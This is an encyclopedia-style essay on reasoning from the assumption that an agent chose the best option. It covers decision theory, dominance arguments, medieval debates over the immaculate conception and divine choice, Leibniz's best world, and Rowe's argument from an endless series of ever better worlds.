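# Inferring What an Optimising Agent Chose from the Assumption That Its Choice Was Best

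## What must be known before "it chose the best" tells us what it chose?

Inference from optimality starts from the assumption that the option an agent chose, or will choose, is at least as good as every other option it had (the optimality assumption). The conclusion may be about which option the agent took or will take, what it wants, or what the world around it is like. An agent here is anything that faces alternatives and ends up with one of them. Theologians have reasoned this way about what a perfect God would create, economists about consumers and firms, biologists about the products of natural selection, and artificial intelligence researchers about trained systems.

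### What the bare claim leaves open

The assumption that an agent chose the best option does not, by itself, rule out any option. Suppose an agent picks one of three envelopes, red, green or blue, and an observer knows only that it picked the best one. Red is best under a measure that gives red the value 1 and the others 0, and similar measures make green or blue best. If the observer allows any measure, learning that the agent chose the best envelope gives them no more reason to expect red than they had before.

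In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland wrote that the basic premise of his discipline is that "For all decision makers there is something they maximize", and he held that no observation could refute a statement of that form. Utility is the economists' word for the measure by which an agent ranks its options. *Instrumental Rationality versus Practical* (2016) describes a purely formal reading of utility, under which a person "cannot do other than maximize her utility".

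Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, replied that Boland's statement becomes refutable once the "something" has to stay the same from one choice to the next. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers bundle a to bundle b, takes b over c, and takes c over a. If the consumer were maximising a single function V in all three choices, then V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a), a contradiction. Holding the measure fixed also supports the modest prediction that an agent that took red as its one best envelope out of three should take red again when somebody removes the blue one.

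How much this tells an observer is disputed. In *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) similarly define a maximiser as an agent for which a single ordering of all possible options ranks every pick highest in the set it came from. The economist Bruce Caldwell had objected that an apparent inconsistency might only reflect a change in the agent's preferences or information. They answer that the hypothesis can be stated so that it forbids such changes, but they still conclude that an outside observer never has valid grounds, from choices alone, for declaring the consistency conditions either satisfied or violated. Whoever is right, the dispute concerns series of choices, and assuming that an unknown measure is fixed does not help an observer predict the first choice in a series.

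In *The Rationality Principle* (1967), Karl Popper called the assumption that people act appropriately to their situation "an almost empty principle". He held that social scientists can test only the model of the situation, which includes the agent's aims and knowledge. When a prediction fails, he advised blaming the model rather than the principle, because we learn more that way. The principle predicts nothing without added premises about aims, options or beliefs, which philosophers of science call auxiliary assumptions.

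### The rule with its premises filled in

Let O be the option set, everything the agent could have done in the situation, and let S be the set of states the world might be in. In the classic framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, takes as his starting point, an action is a function from states to outcomes: fix the option and the state, and the outcome follows. Write p(s) for the probability the agent gives to state s, and v(o, s) for the value of what option o brings about in s. Here v is the value function, the measure by which the agent ranks outcomes and, through them, options. The expected value of an option is

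EV(o) = Σ p(s) · v(o, s), summed over all states s,

and the optimality assumption becomes

c ∈ argmax EV(o), taken over all o in O.

The choice c is an option whose expected value no other option exceeds. The values are the agent's own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) stresses, and so are the probabilities. If the agent knows the state, p assigns that state probability 1, and the agent chooses an option with the highest value in that state.

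Forward inference is reasoning from the optimality assumption and a value function to what the agent chose or will choose. Set out in full, it runs:

1. The agent's option set is O.
2. The agent's value function is v.
3. The agent gives the states the probabilities p.
4. Under v and p, exactly one option in O, call it a, has the highest expected value.
5. The agent selects an option with the highest expected value.
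6. The agent carries out what it selects.
7. Therefore the agent does a.

Only premise 5 is the optimality assumption. The others are the auxiliary assumptions, and each can fail by itself.

The option set must include things the agent did not do. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that if only the act performed has consequences, then it trivially has the best consequences, and also the worst. The set must also be complete. Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* requires that the alternatives exclude one another, cover every option and be finite in number. An outside observer will usually find it hardest to check that every option is covered.

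A ranking of outcomes is enough for the value function v only when the agent faces no uncertainty. Otherwise the observer also needs to know how far apart the outcomes lie in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. An even chance of 2 or 4 has an expectation of 3, and an even chance of 0 or 5 has an expectation of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's expectation to 5, which makes it the better choice. A measure of how well things go for the agent may also not serve as v. In a 1977 passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Amartya Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. Somebody who knows what would be good for the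 agent may know the agent's interests and welfare without knowing what the agent actually does.

Premise 4 fails when options tie for best, or when every option has a better alternative. Popper's example of a flustered driver, desperately trying to park where there is no space, casts doubt on both premises 5 and 6. The driver may have stopped weighing his options, or he may have chosen sensibly but carried out his choice badly. Popper concluded that the rationality principle is strictly false, but a good approximation.

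The same formula also supports backward inference, which is reasoning from the optimality assumption and an observed choice to the agent's value function. The philosopher Michael Smith gives an example in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger who would benefit slightly more from it. Smith stipulates that Bloggs believes this, and believes the consequences to be otherwise identical. When Bloggs gives the money to his child, we learn that he cares more about his child than about strangers. We could not infer this without the stipulation, because an impartial Bloggs who thought his child would benefit more would have made the same choice.

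Inference to facts means inferring how the world is from an observed choice, a known value function and the assumption that the choice was optimal. If a taxi driver who wants to arrive quickly turns off the direct road, her passenger may conclude that there is a jam ahead. He must assume that she knows something about the traffic, because a choice reflects the facts only through the agent's beliefs.

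### An option that looks best and is never chosen

"Best" can mean best by the agent's values or best by the observer's. It can also mean best given the agent's information or best in fact. The second pair is easier to confuse, because an agent and an observer may want the same thing and still disagree about what to do.

In *What We Together Do*, Derek Parfit (1988) drew the distinction for morality. An act is subjectively right if it is what I ought to do given what I have reason to believe, and objectively right if it is what I ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts. In his example, floodwater is rising in a mine, and the miners are all in one of two shafts, equally likely to be in either. There are three floodgates. Closing the first saves ten people if the miners are in shaft A and nobody otherwise, closing the second does the same for the other shaft, and closing the third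 saves nine wherever they are. Parfit says we ought to close the third gate, although this act "is certain to be objectively wrong".

Stripped of the mine, the case has two equally likely states and three options:

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Expected value at even odds | Probability of being best in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |

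An observer who shares the agent's values but does not know the state would take B. The agent will also take B if it is as ignorant as the observer, but if it knows the state, it takes A in state 1 and C in state 2, and never B. The argument "the agent does what is best, B is best, so the agent will do B" then fails, because "best" means best given what the agent knows in the first premise and best given what the observer knows in the second.

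Partial knowledge changes the agent's choice only past a threshold. An agent that gives state 1 probability p expects 10p from A, 9 from B and 10(1 − p) from C. So A is its best option only when p exceeds 0.9, C only when p is below 0.1, and B is best in between. An agent that is 85% sure of the state therefore chooses B, as it would if it knew nothing about the state.

What should the observer forecast, then? Suppose the observer is certain that the agent will do whatever is best by its own values and information, and certain that exactly one option is best in that sense. If the agent chooses option o, then o is the best, because the agent chooses nothing else. Conversely, if o is the best, the agent chooses o, because there is no other best option for it to choose. The two events therefore coincide in every case the observer thinks possible, and they must have the same probability:

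P(the agent chooses o) = P(o is the best option).

For the fully informed agent, this gives 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and 0 for B, as in the last column of the table. It also limits forward inference. Being certain that the agent will choose the best option doesn't help the observer work out which option is best, so the forecast can be no sharper than the observer's own opinion about what is best for such an agent.

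Statisticians who model choice use the same identity. In the random utility model, which McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability that a subject selects an option equals the probability that its utility exceeds that of every other option. McFadden notes that the model is formally the same whether the randomness comes from one person drawing a new utility function for each choice or from an experimenter drawing people at random from a population whose utility functions differ but stay fixed. Train states the point more generally, without mentioning optimality. Factors that the researcher observes and factors that the researcher doesn't together determine what the agent does, and the probability of a choice is the probability that the unobserved factors take values that produce it. Optimality is one hypothesis about how the factors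 produce the choice.

B's zero shows that an option's average value does not determine how often it will be the best, and McFadden gives a similar example. He describes people who are, on average, indifferent between a pony and a bicycle, and adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. A model that uses only average values treats the three as equals and predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time. But people who wanted the pony still want it, so the pony should keep its half and the bicycles should share the other half. How often each option is the best depends on how the options' values vary together across the cases the observer cannot tell apart. In the table, C does well whenever A does badly, so one of them always beats B.

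### What seeing A reveals

Suppose the observer sees the agent take A. If the agent was fully informed, the state is 1, and the observer has learned this without any direct evidence of the state. The observer can reach the same conclusion without being confident that the agent was informed. Suppose there was only a one in ten chance that the agent knew the state, and that otherwise it was as ignorant as the observer. An ignorant agent would have taken B, so the observer can still conclude from A that the state is 1. If the agent had taken B, the observer could have concluded that it did not know the state.

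If the agent had only partial information, and we don't know what it was, its choice of A shows only that it put the probability of state 1 above 0.9. An observer who trusts that the agent started from the same even odds and weighed further evidence correctly should also put that probability above 0.9.

All this depends heavily on premise 6. Suppose the agent still has a one in ten chance of being informed, but an ignorant agent takes A by mistake one time in ten, whatever the state. The probability of seeing A is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in state 1 and 0.09 in state 2. An observer who sees A can be only about 68% confident of state 1 (0.19 out of 0.28), but would be certain of it if ignorant agents never made this mistake.

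The inference also depends on the value function. If the informed agent instead wants the payoff to be as low as possible, it chooses C in state 1 and A in state 2, so a choice of A now proves that the state is 2 rather than 1. An observer who knows neither the aim nor the state learns from A only that either the agent wants high payoffs and the state is 1, or it wants low payoffs and the state is 2.

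An incomplete option set causes a different kind of error. Suppose the ignorant agent could give up half a unit to learn the state before choosing. It would then get 9.5 in either state, which is better than B. An observer who overlooked this option would confidently predict B and mistake the agent's eventual choice of A for a blunder.

### Ruling options out

An observer who cannot identify the agent's choice can often still rule out some options. Suppose the table also included an option D that pays 8 in state 1 and 7 in state 2. B pays more in both states, so it has a higher expected value than D whatever probabilities the agent assigns to them. D is therefore dominated, meaning that another option does better in every state, and the observer can exclude it for any agent that chooses by expected value, without knowing whether the agent is informed. The observer can exclude B only by assuming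 that the agent knows the state or is very nearly sure of it.

An option can sometimes be ruled out even when no single rival does better in every state. Suppose B and D are removed and option E pays 4 in both states. A pays more than E in state 1 and less in state 2, and C does the reverse. But tossing a fair coin between A and C gives an expected 5 in each state, so whatever the agent believes, at least one of A and C has an expected value of 5 or more, and E is never best. *Rationalizability*, a chapter of MIT course notes on game theory, relies on the same fact: a strategy that does worse than some mixture of others, whatever happens, cannot be a best response to any belief. With finitely many options and states, every option that can't be ruled out this way is best, or ties for best, under some belief, so the observer can't rule out any more without learning something about what the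 agent believes.

Ruling out E requires knowing more about the agent's value function than ruling out D does. Any agent that prefers more to less will rank D below B. But if the payoffs are sums of money and the agent values money by its square root, as a cautious person might, E is worth 2 in each state, while A is worth about 3.16 in one state and nothing in the other. At even odds, A and C are each worth about 1.58 on average, so E is the best of the three.

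Both exclusions also assume that the agent's choice does not affect which state obtains. Savage's theory requires this independence, and Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, presents Richard Jeffrey's later theory as an improvement because it covers states that depend on acts. Suppose passing an exam gives a student 10 units of utility and revising lowers her utility by 1. Whether she passes or fails, she would have been better off by 1 if she had not revised, so not revising dominates revising. But if revising raises her chance of passing from 30% to 80%, its expected utility is 7, compared with 3 for not revising. An observer who ruled out revising by dominance would therefore rule out the option she chooses.

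## How have theologians argued from what is best to what God did?

A theologian who infers what God did from what is best seems better placed than someone predicting a human choice. Because God knows all the facts, the option that looks best to him is the best, and because he is almighty, he succeeds in whatever he decides to do. The theologian must still say which options God had and how God ranks them, and must assume that God always takes the one he ranks highest. Theologians have disputed all three points.

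### Could, fitting, did

The best-known argument of this kind concerns Mary, the mother of Jesus. Western Christians have traditionally held that all descendants of Adam inherit original sin, a guilt they have before doing anything themselves. According to the doctrine of the immaculate conception, God kept Mary free of it from the first moment of her existence. A Latin tag sums up the argument for this: *potuit, decuit, ergo fecit* ("he could do it, it was fitting, therefore he did it").

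The University of Dayton's *John Duns Scotus on the Immaculate Conception* credits the tag to Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian, while other accounts credit one of his pupils. Anselm wrote that it was fitting for Mary to have the greatest purity conceivable below God's, but he did not conclude that she was conceived without original sin. In his *Cur Deus Homo* (Why God Became Man), his partner in the dialogue, Boso, says that she was born with it, and Anselm replies by explaining how she was cleansed.

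The pupil was Eadmer, in *Tract on the Conception of St Mary* (English translation 2021). He observes that a chestnut forms inside a prickly husk but has no prickles itself. If God can arrange that, he could let a human body form among the thorns of sin without harm. "Clearly he could. If, therefore, he willed it, then he did it." Eadmer's middle verb is "willed", not "was fitting", so the step from "could" and "willed" to "did" needs only God's power. The hard part is showing that God willed it. Eadmer argues that whatever good thing God ever willed for anyone else, he surely willed for his own mother. God sanctified the prophet Jeremiah and John the Baptist in the womb, and would hardly have done less for her. Eadmer appeals to fittingness a little later, when he compares God to a builder who would not knowingly start a palace on an unsound foundation. He adds that he will not dissent if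 the Church holds a different view.

Salvador-González (2025), in *William of Ware's Arguments in Defense of Mary's Immaculate Conception*, credits the Franciscan William of Ware with starting the movement for this doctrine at Oxford in the thirteenth century. Duns Scotus, its most famous defender, came soon afterwards. In *The Immaculate Conception of the Blessed Virgin*, he lists three things God could have done: keep Mary from ever having original sin, let her have it for a single instant, or let her have it for some time and then remove it. He writes that God knows which of these happened, but that it seems "probable" that one should attribute to Mary whatever is more excellent, if this contradicts neither the Church nor Scripture.

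The formula *potuit, decuit, ergo fecit* ("he could, it was fitting, therefore he did it") does not occur in this text and seems to be the work of later followers of Scotus. It makes a stronger claim than he did. His translator compares his rule for Mary with his remark about Christ that, if ignorance forces him to err, he would rather praise too much than too little. Somebody could follow that policy without thinking that the higher praise is more likely to be true, whereas *ergo fecit* asserts that God did what was fitting.

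As an argument about a fact, the tag needs a premise that it leaves unstated, the third in this list:

1. God could have kept Mary free of original sin from the start.
2. Doing so was more fitting than anything else he could have done in the matter.
3. God always does what is most fitting.
4. Therefore God kept her free of original sin from the start.

Premise 2 needs the comparative "more fitting" because several incompatible acts might each be fitting. Premise 1 places the act among God's options, premise 2 ranks it, and premise 3 is the optimality assumption.

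Much of the medieval dispute was about premise 2, and both sides appealed to the excellence of Christ. According to the common opinion, as Duns Scotus reports it, Christ opened the door of heaven to everyone as universal redeemer. Mary would not have needed him to open it if she had been without original sin, so she must have had it. Bernard of Clairvaux had objected, in William of Ware's summary, that Mary does not want an honour that takes away from her Son's.

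Scotus reversed this argument. A perfect mediator, he says, must mediate in the most perfect way possible for at least one person, and preventing an offence is more perfect than obtaining pardon for it. He imagines a king so offended by a subject that he disinherits the subject's children. A mediator might persuade the king to restore their inheritance, but the king would still be offended with each child at birth. A better mediator would prevent the king from ever being offended with one of them. On this view, Mary owed Christ more than anyone else did, because she would have contracted original sin if he had not prevented it.

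The two sides therefore agreed that God wanted to honour Christ, but disagreed about which act honoured him more. They needed a theory of redemption to settle that. Pope Pius IX made the doctrine binding in 1854. His definition, which *The Immaculate Conception of the Blessed Virgin Mary* (2010) quotes, gives God's revelation of the doctrine, rather than its fittingness, as the reason to believe it.

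### Anselm's necessity and Aquinas's alternatives

In *Cur Deus Homo*, finished in the 1090s, Anselm made the more ambitious attempt to prove that God had to become man, without relying on anything known about Christ. He starts with correspondences, arguing that since death came through a man's disobedience, it was fitting that life should return through a man's obedience. Boso, his partner in the dialogue, replies that unbelievers will see these as pretty pictures painted on a cloud, and asks for a solid argument to support them.

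Anselm argues roughly as follows. God made human beings for happiness and will not leave his plan unfinished. By sinning, they withhold the honour they owe him. It would not be fitting for God to overlook this, because he would then treat the sinner and the innocent alike. So he must either punish them, which would defeat the plan, or receive satisfaction, meaning repayment that makes up for the offence. The repayment must be worth more than everything other than God, so only God can make it. But human beings owe it, so only a human being ought to make it. Someone who is both God and man must therefore make it.

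Several of these steps pass from "it would not be fitting" to "God cannot". Anselm allows this by the rule that, in God's case, the slightest unfittingness makes an act impossible and the slightest reason makes an act necessary, unless a greater reason outweighs it. The necessity comes from God's own unchanging character, not from compulsion. Fittingness proves what God did only to someone who can be sure that no weightier reason lies on the other side. Anselm seems to have recognised this difficulty, since he asks Boso to treat whatever he says without higher authority as his opinion for the time being, until God shows him something better.

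In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas rejected the rule's consequence. In *God's Power*, a question from the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he considers the view that God's wisdom and justice restrict him to the order of things he made. Aquinas replies that a wise maker bases his plan on his purpose, so he must choose a particular plan only if no other fits that purpose exactly. God's purpose is his own goodness, which exceeds anything he could create, so no single order is the only wise one. He could always have made better things than he did. But Aquinas thinks the order of the things that do exist cannot be improved, just as tightening one string of a harp too far would spoil its sound.

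In the third part of the *Summa* he applies this to the incarnation, God's becoming man in Christ. Something can be necessary for an end because the end is impossible without it, as food is for staying alive, or because it achieves the end better, as a horse does for a journey. Aquinas says that the incarnation was necessary for saving humanity only in the second sense, since God could have saved humanity in many other ways. He then lists reasons why this way was a good one, such as that it strengthens hope by showing how much God loves human beings. In the next article he says that we can know only from Scripture about things that depend on God's will alone and are more than creatures are due.

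Anselm and Aquinas may therefore cite the same good effect of the incarnation for different purposes. Anselm uses it to help show that the incarnation had to happen. Aquinas already believes that it happened and wants to understand why, but an observer could not have used his reasons to predict which of the many possible ways of saving humanity God would choose.

### Whether God had anything else to choose

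Aquinas thought that one arrangement of the things God made was better than the others. In *Scotus on the Possibility of a Better World*, Pini compares this view to a jigsaw puzzle, whose pieces fit together in only one way, and Scotus's view to a construction toy, whose pieces fit together in many. Scotus held that no possible arrangement is better than another until God wills one, and that the one he wills is good because he wills it.

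Augustine had written that God has made whatever right reason shows you to be better. Taken at face value, this means you can infer what exists by working out what is better. As Pini explains, Bonaventure, a contemporary of Aquinas, took it to mean that the order of the present world could not be more suitable for the things in it. Scotus took it to mean that nothing is better than what God has willed, since his willing it makes it so. On Scotus's reading, the maxim is true whatever God does, and a person has to find out what God willed before knowing what was better.

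Scotus could still argue that God probably did the more excellent thing for Mary, perhaps because he was reasoning within the order that God had already chosen. Once God has willed that Christ should redeem humanity, some ways of treating Christ's mother may suit that decision better than others. This reading would also explain the word "probable". But interpreters disagree about whether Scotus's God has reasons for his choices at all.

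A recent dispute goes further, to whether God literally had other options. De La Noval (2025) argues in *'God could have not created'* that the common claim quoted in the title can at best be a metaphor if God is as Aquinas describes him. When we say that a man now in a pub might have gone to see a film, we refer to an earlier time when his evening was still open, and we assume he had a potential that he could have realised in more than one way. We also need to know enough about him to tell what he is from what he merely happens to be doing. De La Noval argues that none of this can apply to God, because classical theology places God outside time, denies that he has any unrealised potential, and holds that nobody in this life grasps his nature.

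Many theologians object that a God who could not have refrained from creating would not be free, or would not be distinct from his creation. De La Noval also sets out an objection based on God's power. Astronomers inferred some facts about Neptune from its effect on Uranus's orbit before anyone had knowingly observed it. Theologians might likewise infer from the world that its cause has unlimited power, and a power that could produce only this world would not be unlimited. De La Noval does not refute this objection, but concludes that affirming the claim and denying it both seem to conflict with the classical idea of God. He leaves open whether the conflict is real.

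If God had no alternatives, the optimality assumption is trivially true of him. Theologians could still argue from fittingness, because someone who does not know what God did can list the candidate acts and compare them without claiming that God could have done each one. But they would need some other reason to think that God's only possible act is the best on the list, since God did not choose it over the others.

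### What is best for each creature

Muslim theologians debated the optimality assumption in a more general form. The Mu'tazilites, a school that flourished in Basra and Baghdad between the eighth and eleventh centuries, taught that human reason can tell good from evil and that a just God acts for the benefit of his creatures. Many concluded that he must do what is best for them, in Arabic *al-aslah*. The Baghdad branch applied this to worldly welfare as well as religion, while the Basra branch generally restricted it to religion, meaning what helps people fulfil the duties God has given them.

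Opponents told a story against the doctrine. In it, al-Ash'ari, who broke with the Mu'tazilites in the early tenth century and founded a rival school, asks his teacher al-Jubba'i about three brothers, one who died pious, one who died wicked, and one who died as a child. Al-Jubba'i says that the pious brother is in paradise and the wicked one in hell, while the child is safe but has no reward. If the child complained that God should have let him live and earn paradise, al-Jubba'i says, God would reply that the child would have grown up wicked, so an early death was best for him. Al-Jubba'i has no answer when al-Ash'ari says that the wicked brother would then ask why God did not let him die young too.

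Historians doubt that this conversation took place, but the objection does not depend on whether it did. In answering the child, al-Jubba'i commits himself to the view that dying young is better than living on for someone who would otherwise end up in hell. By that standard, God did not do what was best for the wicked brother. As Mongin argued about consumers, a claim that an agent maximises something can fail once the measure has to stay the same from one case to the next.

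A Mu'tazilite can change the ranking. 'Abd al-Jabbar, a leading Basra theologian who died in 1025, held that God benefits people by giving them the chance to earn paradise, even when he knows that they will waste it. This answers the wicked brother, but the child can now complain that he never had the chance. The theologian might reply that God owes nobody a longer life, but he would then no longer be explaining the child's death by what was best for the child. Al-Ash'ari's school concluded instead that God owes his creatures nothing and that no standard binds him. This answers the brothers' complaints, but it also means that nobody can work out from a standard what God will do.

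### Leibniz's best world

Another reply is that God does what is best on the whole, which may not be best for each creature. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took this view in his *Theodicy* (1710). His principle of the best is that God, being perfectly wise and good, chooses the best of all possible worlds, where a world includes all things and events throughout time. This requires that there be a best possible world, which Aquinas had denied. The wicked brother's life could belong to the best world even though it goes badly for him. Leibniz added that God's choice is certain but only morally necessary, since the other worlds remain possible in themselves.

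In the *Theodicy*, Leibniz mostly argues from what God did to what is best, rather than from what is best to what God did. He grants that we can imagine worlds without sin or unhappiness, but says that they would be much inferior to ours. He admits that he cannot show this in detail, because nobody can survey infinitely many worlds and compare them. He says that we must instead judge from the effect, and infer that this world is the best from the fact that God has chosen it.

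This is an inference to facts. We can see what God chose, God's preference for the best supplies the value function, and the conclusion is about how this world compares with all the others, which no human being can check. The argument isn't circular, because Leibniz thought he could prove God's existence and perfection without first showing that the world is excellent. But it doesn't help predict what the world contains. Someone who learns that an earthquake has destroyed a city will infer that a world without the earthquake would have been worse overall, but if the city had survived, the same reasoning would have led them to infer that its destruction would have made things worse.

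Leibniz sometimes said what makes a world good. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he wrote that God chose the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in phenomena, and in optics he used a similar principle to derive the path of a ray of light. Simplicity of laws is a criterion an investigator can apply, unlike the word "best" alone.

### Butler on judging beforehand

In *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), the English churchman Joseph Butler answered critics who rejected the Christian revelation because it was not what they would have expected from God. He argued that we are poor judges beforehand of what a revelation would contain. His evidence was the natural world, which his opponents agreed was God's work. We would not have guessed, he said, that God would make people so much better at discovering the motions of the planets than the causes and cures of disease, which matter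 far more to them. If our expectations would have been wrong about nature, we have no reason to trust them about revelation. Butler compared us to a subject who doesn't understand how his prince governs by ordinary laws, and so can hardly judge how the prince should act when he suspends those laws in an emergency.

Butler still allowed reason to judge whether a supposed revelation contains anything plainly immoral or contradictory, but he denied that we can tell in advance which of many morally acceptable courses God will take. He was objecting to people who argued from "God would not do this" to "God did not do it", but his objection applies equally to arguing from "God would do this" to "God did it". Premise 2 of the argument about Mary is a judgement of this kind.

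A defender of fittingness can accept much of this objection. It does not apply to Aquinas's reasons for the incarnation, because he offers them after the event, though for the same reason they do not establish that anything happened. A defender who wants to establish something new can reply that the judgement starts from what God has already done and extends the pattern, so it is not really made beforehand. Butler himself reasons in much the same way from the known course of nature to religion. Eadmer argues like this when he appeals to Jeremiah and John the Baptist, and so does Scotus when he remarks that theologians already believed Christ had preserved Mary from every sin of her own doing.

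Aquinas argued in this way too, despite what he had said about Scripture. He admitted that the Bible does not say that God sanctified Mary before her birth, but thought it reasonable to believe, because God had done as much for Jeremiah and John the Baptist and gave Mary greater privileges than anyone else. He did not take the argument as far as Eadmer had, however. He held that Mary contracted original sin, since otherwise she would not have needed Christ to save her, and that God removed it while she was still in the womb.

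## What follows if no option is uniquely best?

Forward inference requires a single best option. There may not be one because several options tie for best, because every option has a better alternative, or because some options are neither better than, worse than, nor equal to one another. What an observer can still infer depends on which of these reasons applies.

### Ties

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equally good bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. But starving is its worst option, so if we assume that the donkey takes one of its best options, we can infer that it eats one of the bales. We can't infer which one, because something other than the bales' value, such as habit, has to settle that.

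The donkey starves only if we also assume that nothing happens without a sufficient reason why it happens rather than something else. Leibniz accepted this principle and wrote that the donkey would indeed starve if the case were possible, but he thought the two sides of the universe around it could never match exactly. By the same principle, God could not choose between two equally good worlds. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke, in letters he exchanged with Leibniz from 1715, held that God's will is reason enough when the options are equal (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Divine Freedom*). Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, likewise allows that God could freely choose any of several equally good worlds if none were better. In that case, somebody who knew God's ranking perfectly could infer only that the actual world is one of those at the top.

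Ties also loosen the rule that an optimal agent is as likely to choose an option as that option is to be the best. The observer now has only a range:

P(o is the only best option) ≤ P(the agent chooses o) ≤ P(o is among the best options).

The probability that the donkey chooses a given bale has a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1, because a donkey that always turns left chooses just as well as one that turns either way. An observer might forecast one half out of ignorance, but the assumption that the donkey chooses optimally doesn't imply that figure.

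If the donkey goes left, the observer learns only that the left bale is at least as good as the right one. The observer could learn more by adding a handful of hay to the right bale. If the donkey still goes left, the original bales were not equally good.

### Always a better one

Suppose God could create any one of the worlds numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, where world n is worth n and creating nothing is worth 0. Whichever world God creates, the next one would have been better. No option is at least as good as all the others, so the assumption that God chose optimally is false, whereas it is only less informative when options tie for best. An observer who is certain that the agent chose optimally must conclude that it did not face such a series.

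Leibniz argued in the *Theodicy* that God would not have created any world if there were no best one, and concluded that there is a best world because God did create one. Adams (1972) objects in *Must God Create the Best?* that if God created nothing, he would still be choosing something less excellent than he could have, because some created worlds are surely better than none. Leibniz might answer that God would lack a sufficient reason to create any particular world. But God would have even less reason to create nothing, the worst option in the series, so on this principle he could neither create nor refrain.

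Rowe used the endless series to argue against God's existence. The argument depends on what he calls Principle B:

1. If an omniscient being creates a world when it could have created a better one, a morally better being is possible.
2. No being could be morally better than God.
3. Therefore, if every world God could create has a better alternative, God does not create a world.

Rowe adds that it is better to create a good world than to create nothing, so in these circumstances no perfectly good, omnipotent and omniscient being exists. A believer can accept Principle B and infer instead that the series ends and the actual world is at the top. Rowe expects few people to believe this of a world with so much evil.

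The philosopher Thomas Morris objected that failing to do one's best is a defect only if there is a best to do. Rowe replies that he faults God for creating a world when God could always have created a better one, not for failing to create the best one. He imagines a creator who chooses world 1, which perhaps contains no pain and one moment of pleasure for some lower animal, and who defends the choice by saying that no world is best. We would not call this creator perfectly good. The example shows that some choices from an endless series are bad, but Principle B requires that all of them fall short of perfection.

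Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, finds an ambiguity in Rowe's defence of the principle. Rowe says that a being who creates the lesser world does "something less good than it could do", and that any being who knowingly does this falls short of the best possible being. If "something less good" means an act with worse results, the first claim is plausible, but Rowe needs an argument that knowingly doing such an act makes a being fall short. If it means a worse act, the second claim is plausible, but he needs an argument that creating the lesser world is a worse act. People who judge acts only by their results may see no difference between these meanings, but most other moral theories allow an act with worse results to be no worse as an act.

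van Inwagen (2024), in *Improvable Creations*, gives a case in which a better option is always available and nobody seems to be at fault. The Devil tells Susan to pick any probability above zero, and promises to make it the probability that her son will come to a bad end. Whatever she picks, she could have picked a smaller one, yet van Inwagen thinks this has no bearing on whether she is a perfect mother. He goes on to revise the story, to meet the protest that very small risks make no difference. In its original form, the case also differs from the numbered worlds in a way that matters for prediction. Susan can get as close as she likes to the ideal of no risk, so we can expect a good mother to pick a tiny number even though we can't say which. The numbered worlds have no upper limit to get close to.

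### Jove, Juno and Thor

Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder (1994), in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World*, try to describe a blameless choice from an endless series of worlds. Jove, an omnipotent creator, first rejects the worlds that fail certain standards, such as those in which somebody's life is not worth living. He numbers the rest from the worst upwards and builds a device that selects a number at random. The device selects 777, so he creates the world with that number.

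Could another omnipotent being have acted better than Jove? One who created nothing would have done worse. Juno uses an identical device and gets world 999, which makes her luckier than Jove but not morally better. Thor uses no device and picks world 888 because it is better than 777. But if that is reason enough to reject 777, he has the same reason to reject 888 for 999, and so on, so he will never create anything.

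Rowe answered that Thor's standards are higher, since he will not accept any world below 888. *The Real Problem of No Best World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder 1996) asks whether Thor has a reason for drawing the line there. If he has none, he is choosing as arbitrarily as Jove. If his reason is that the worlds above the line are better, it applies to every other line too. He might have some other principle, such as allowing no pointless suffering, but Jove could adopt the strictest such principle unless there are infinitely many, each stricter than the last.

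Rowe later replied that Thor and Jove can follow the same principle of creating no world less good than the least good one each finds acceptable while better ones are available. Thor finds worlds 1 to 800 unacceptable and chooses at random from the rest. Rowe says that for every such creator there could be a better one with a higher minimum. He seems to assume that having a higher minimum makes a creator morally better, but the Howard-Snyders deny that it does when the minimum has no other justification. Kraay (2005) judges that none of the published responses to Rowe is decisive, but that Rowe's argument needs more defence than he gives it.

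Under the standard rules of probability, Jove's device can't give every world the same chance. If each chance were above zero, they would add up to more than 1, and if each were zero, they would add up to 0. The device must therefore favour some worlds, and a second device that always adds one to the number the first one picks would be better. Jove then faces an endless series of better devices. The Howard-Snyders recognise that choosing a device raises the same question as choosing a world, and they admit that Jove could have picked world 777 arbitrarily, without any device.

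Koons (2006), in *What Does God Aim at Maximizing?*, considers a solution he takes from the philosopher Howard Sobel. Suppose world n is worth 2ⁿ and a random device selects it with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each world then contributes 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Sobel objected that moving some probability from worse worlds to better ones would still be an improvement. Koons replies that two infinite expected values might count as equal, in which case no device would be better than this one. God could then choose optimally, but an observer who knew this could not rule out any world, because the device might select any of them.

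### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some threshold, whether or not it is the best. He argued that people do this because they have limited time and powers of reasoning. Somebody looking for a flat may take the first one that meets her requirements, because viewing every flat in the city would take more time than it was worth. Langtry recommends satisficing to anyone who faces an endless series of ever better options, because such a person cannot maximise, and holding out for something better would mean never choosing.

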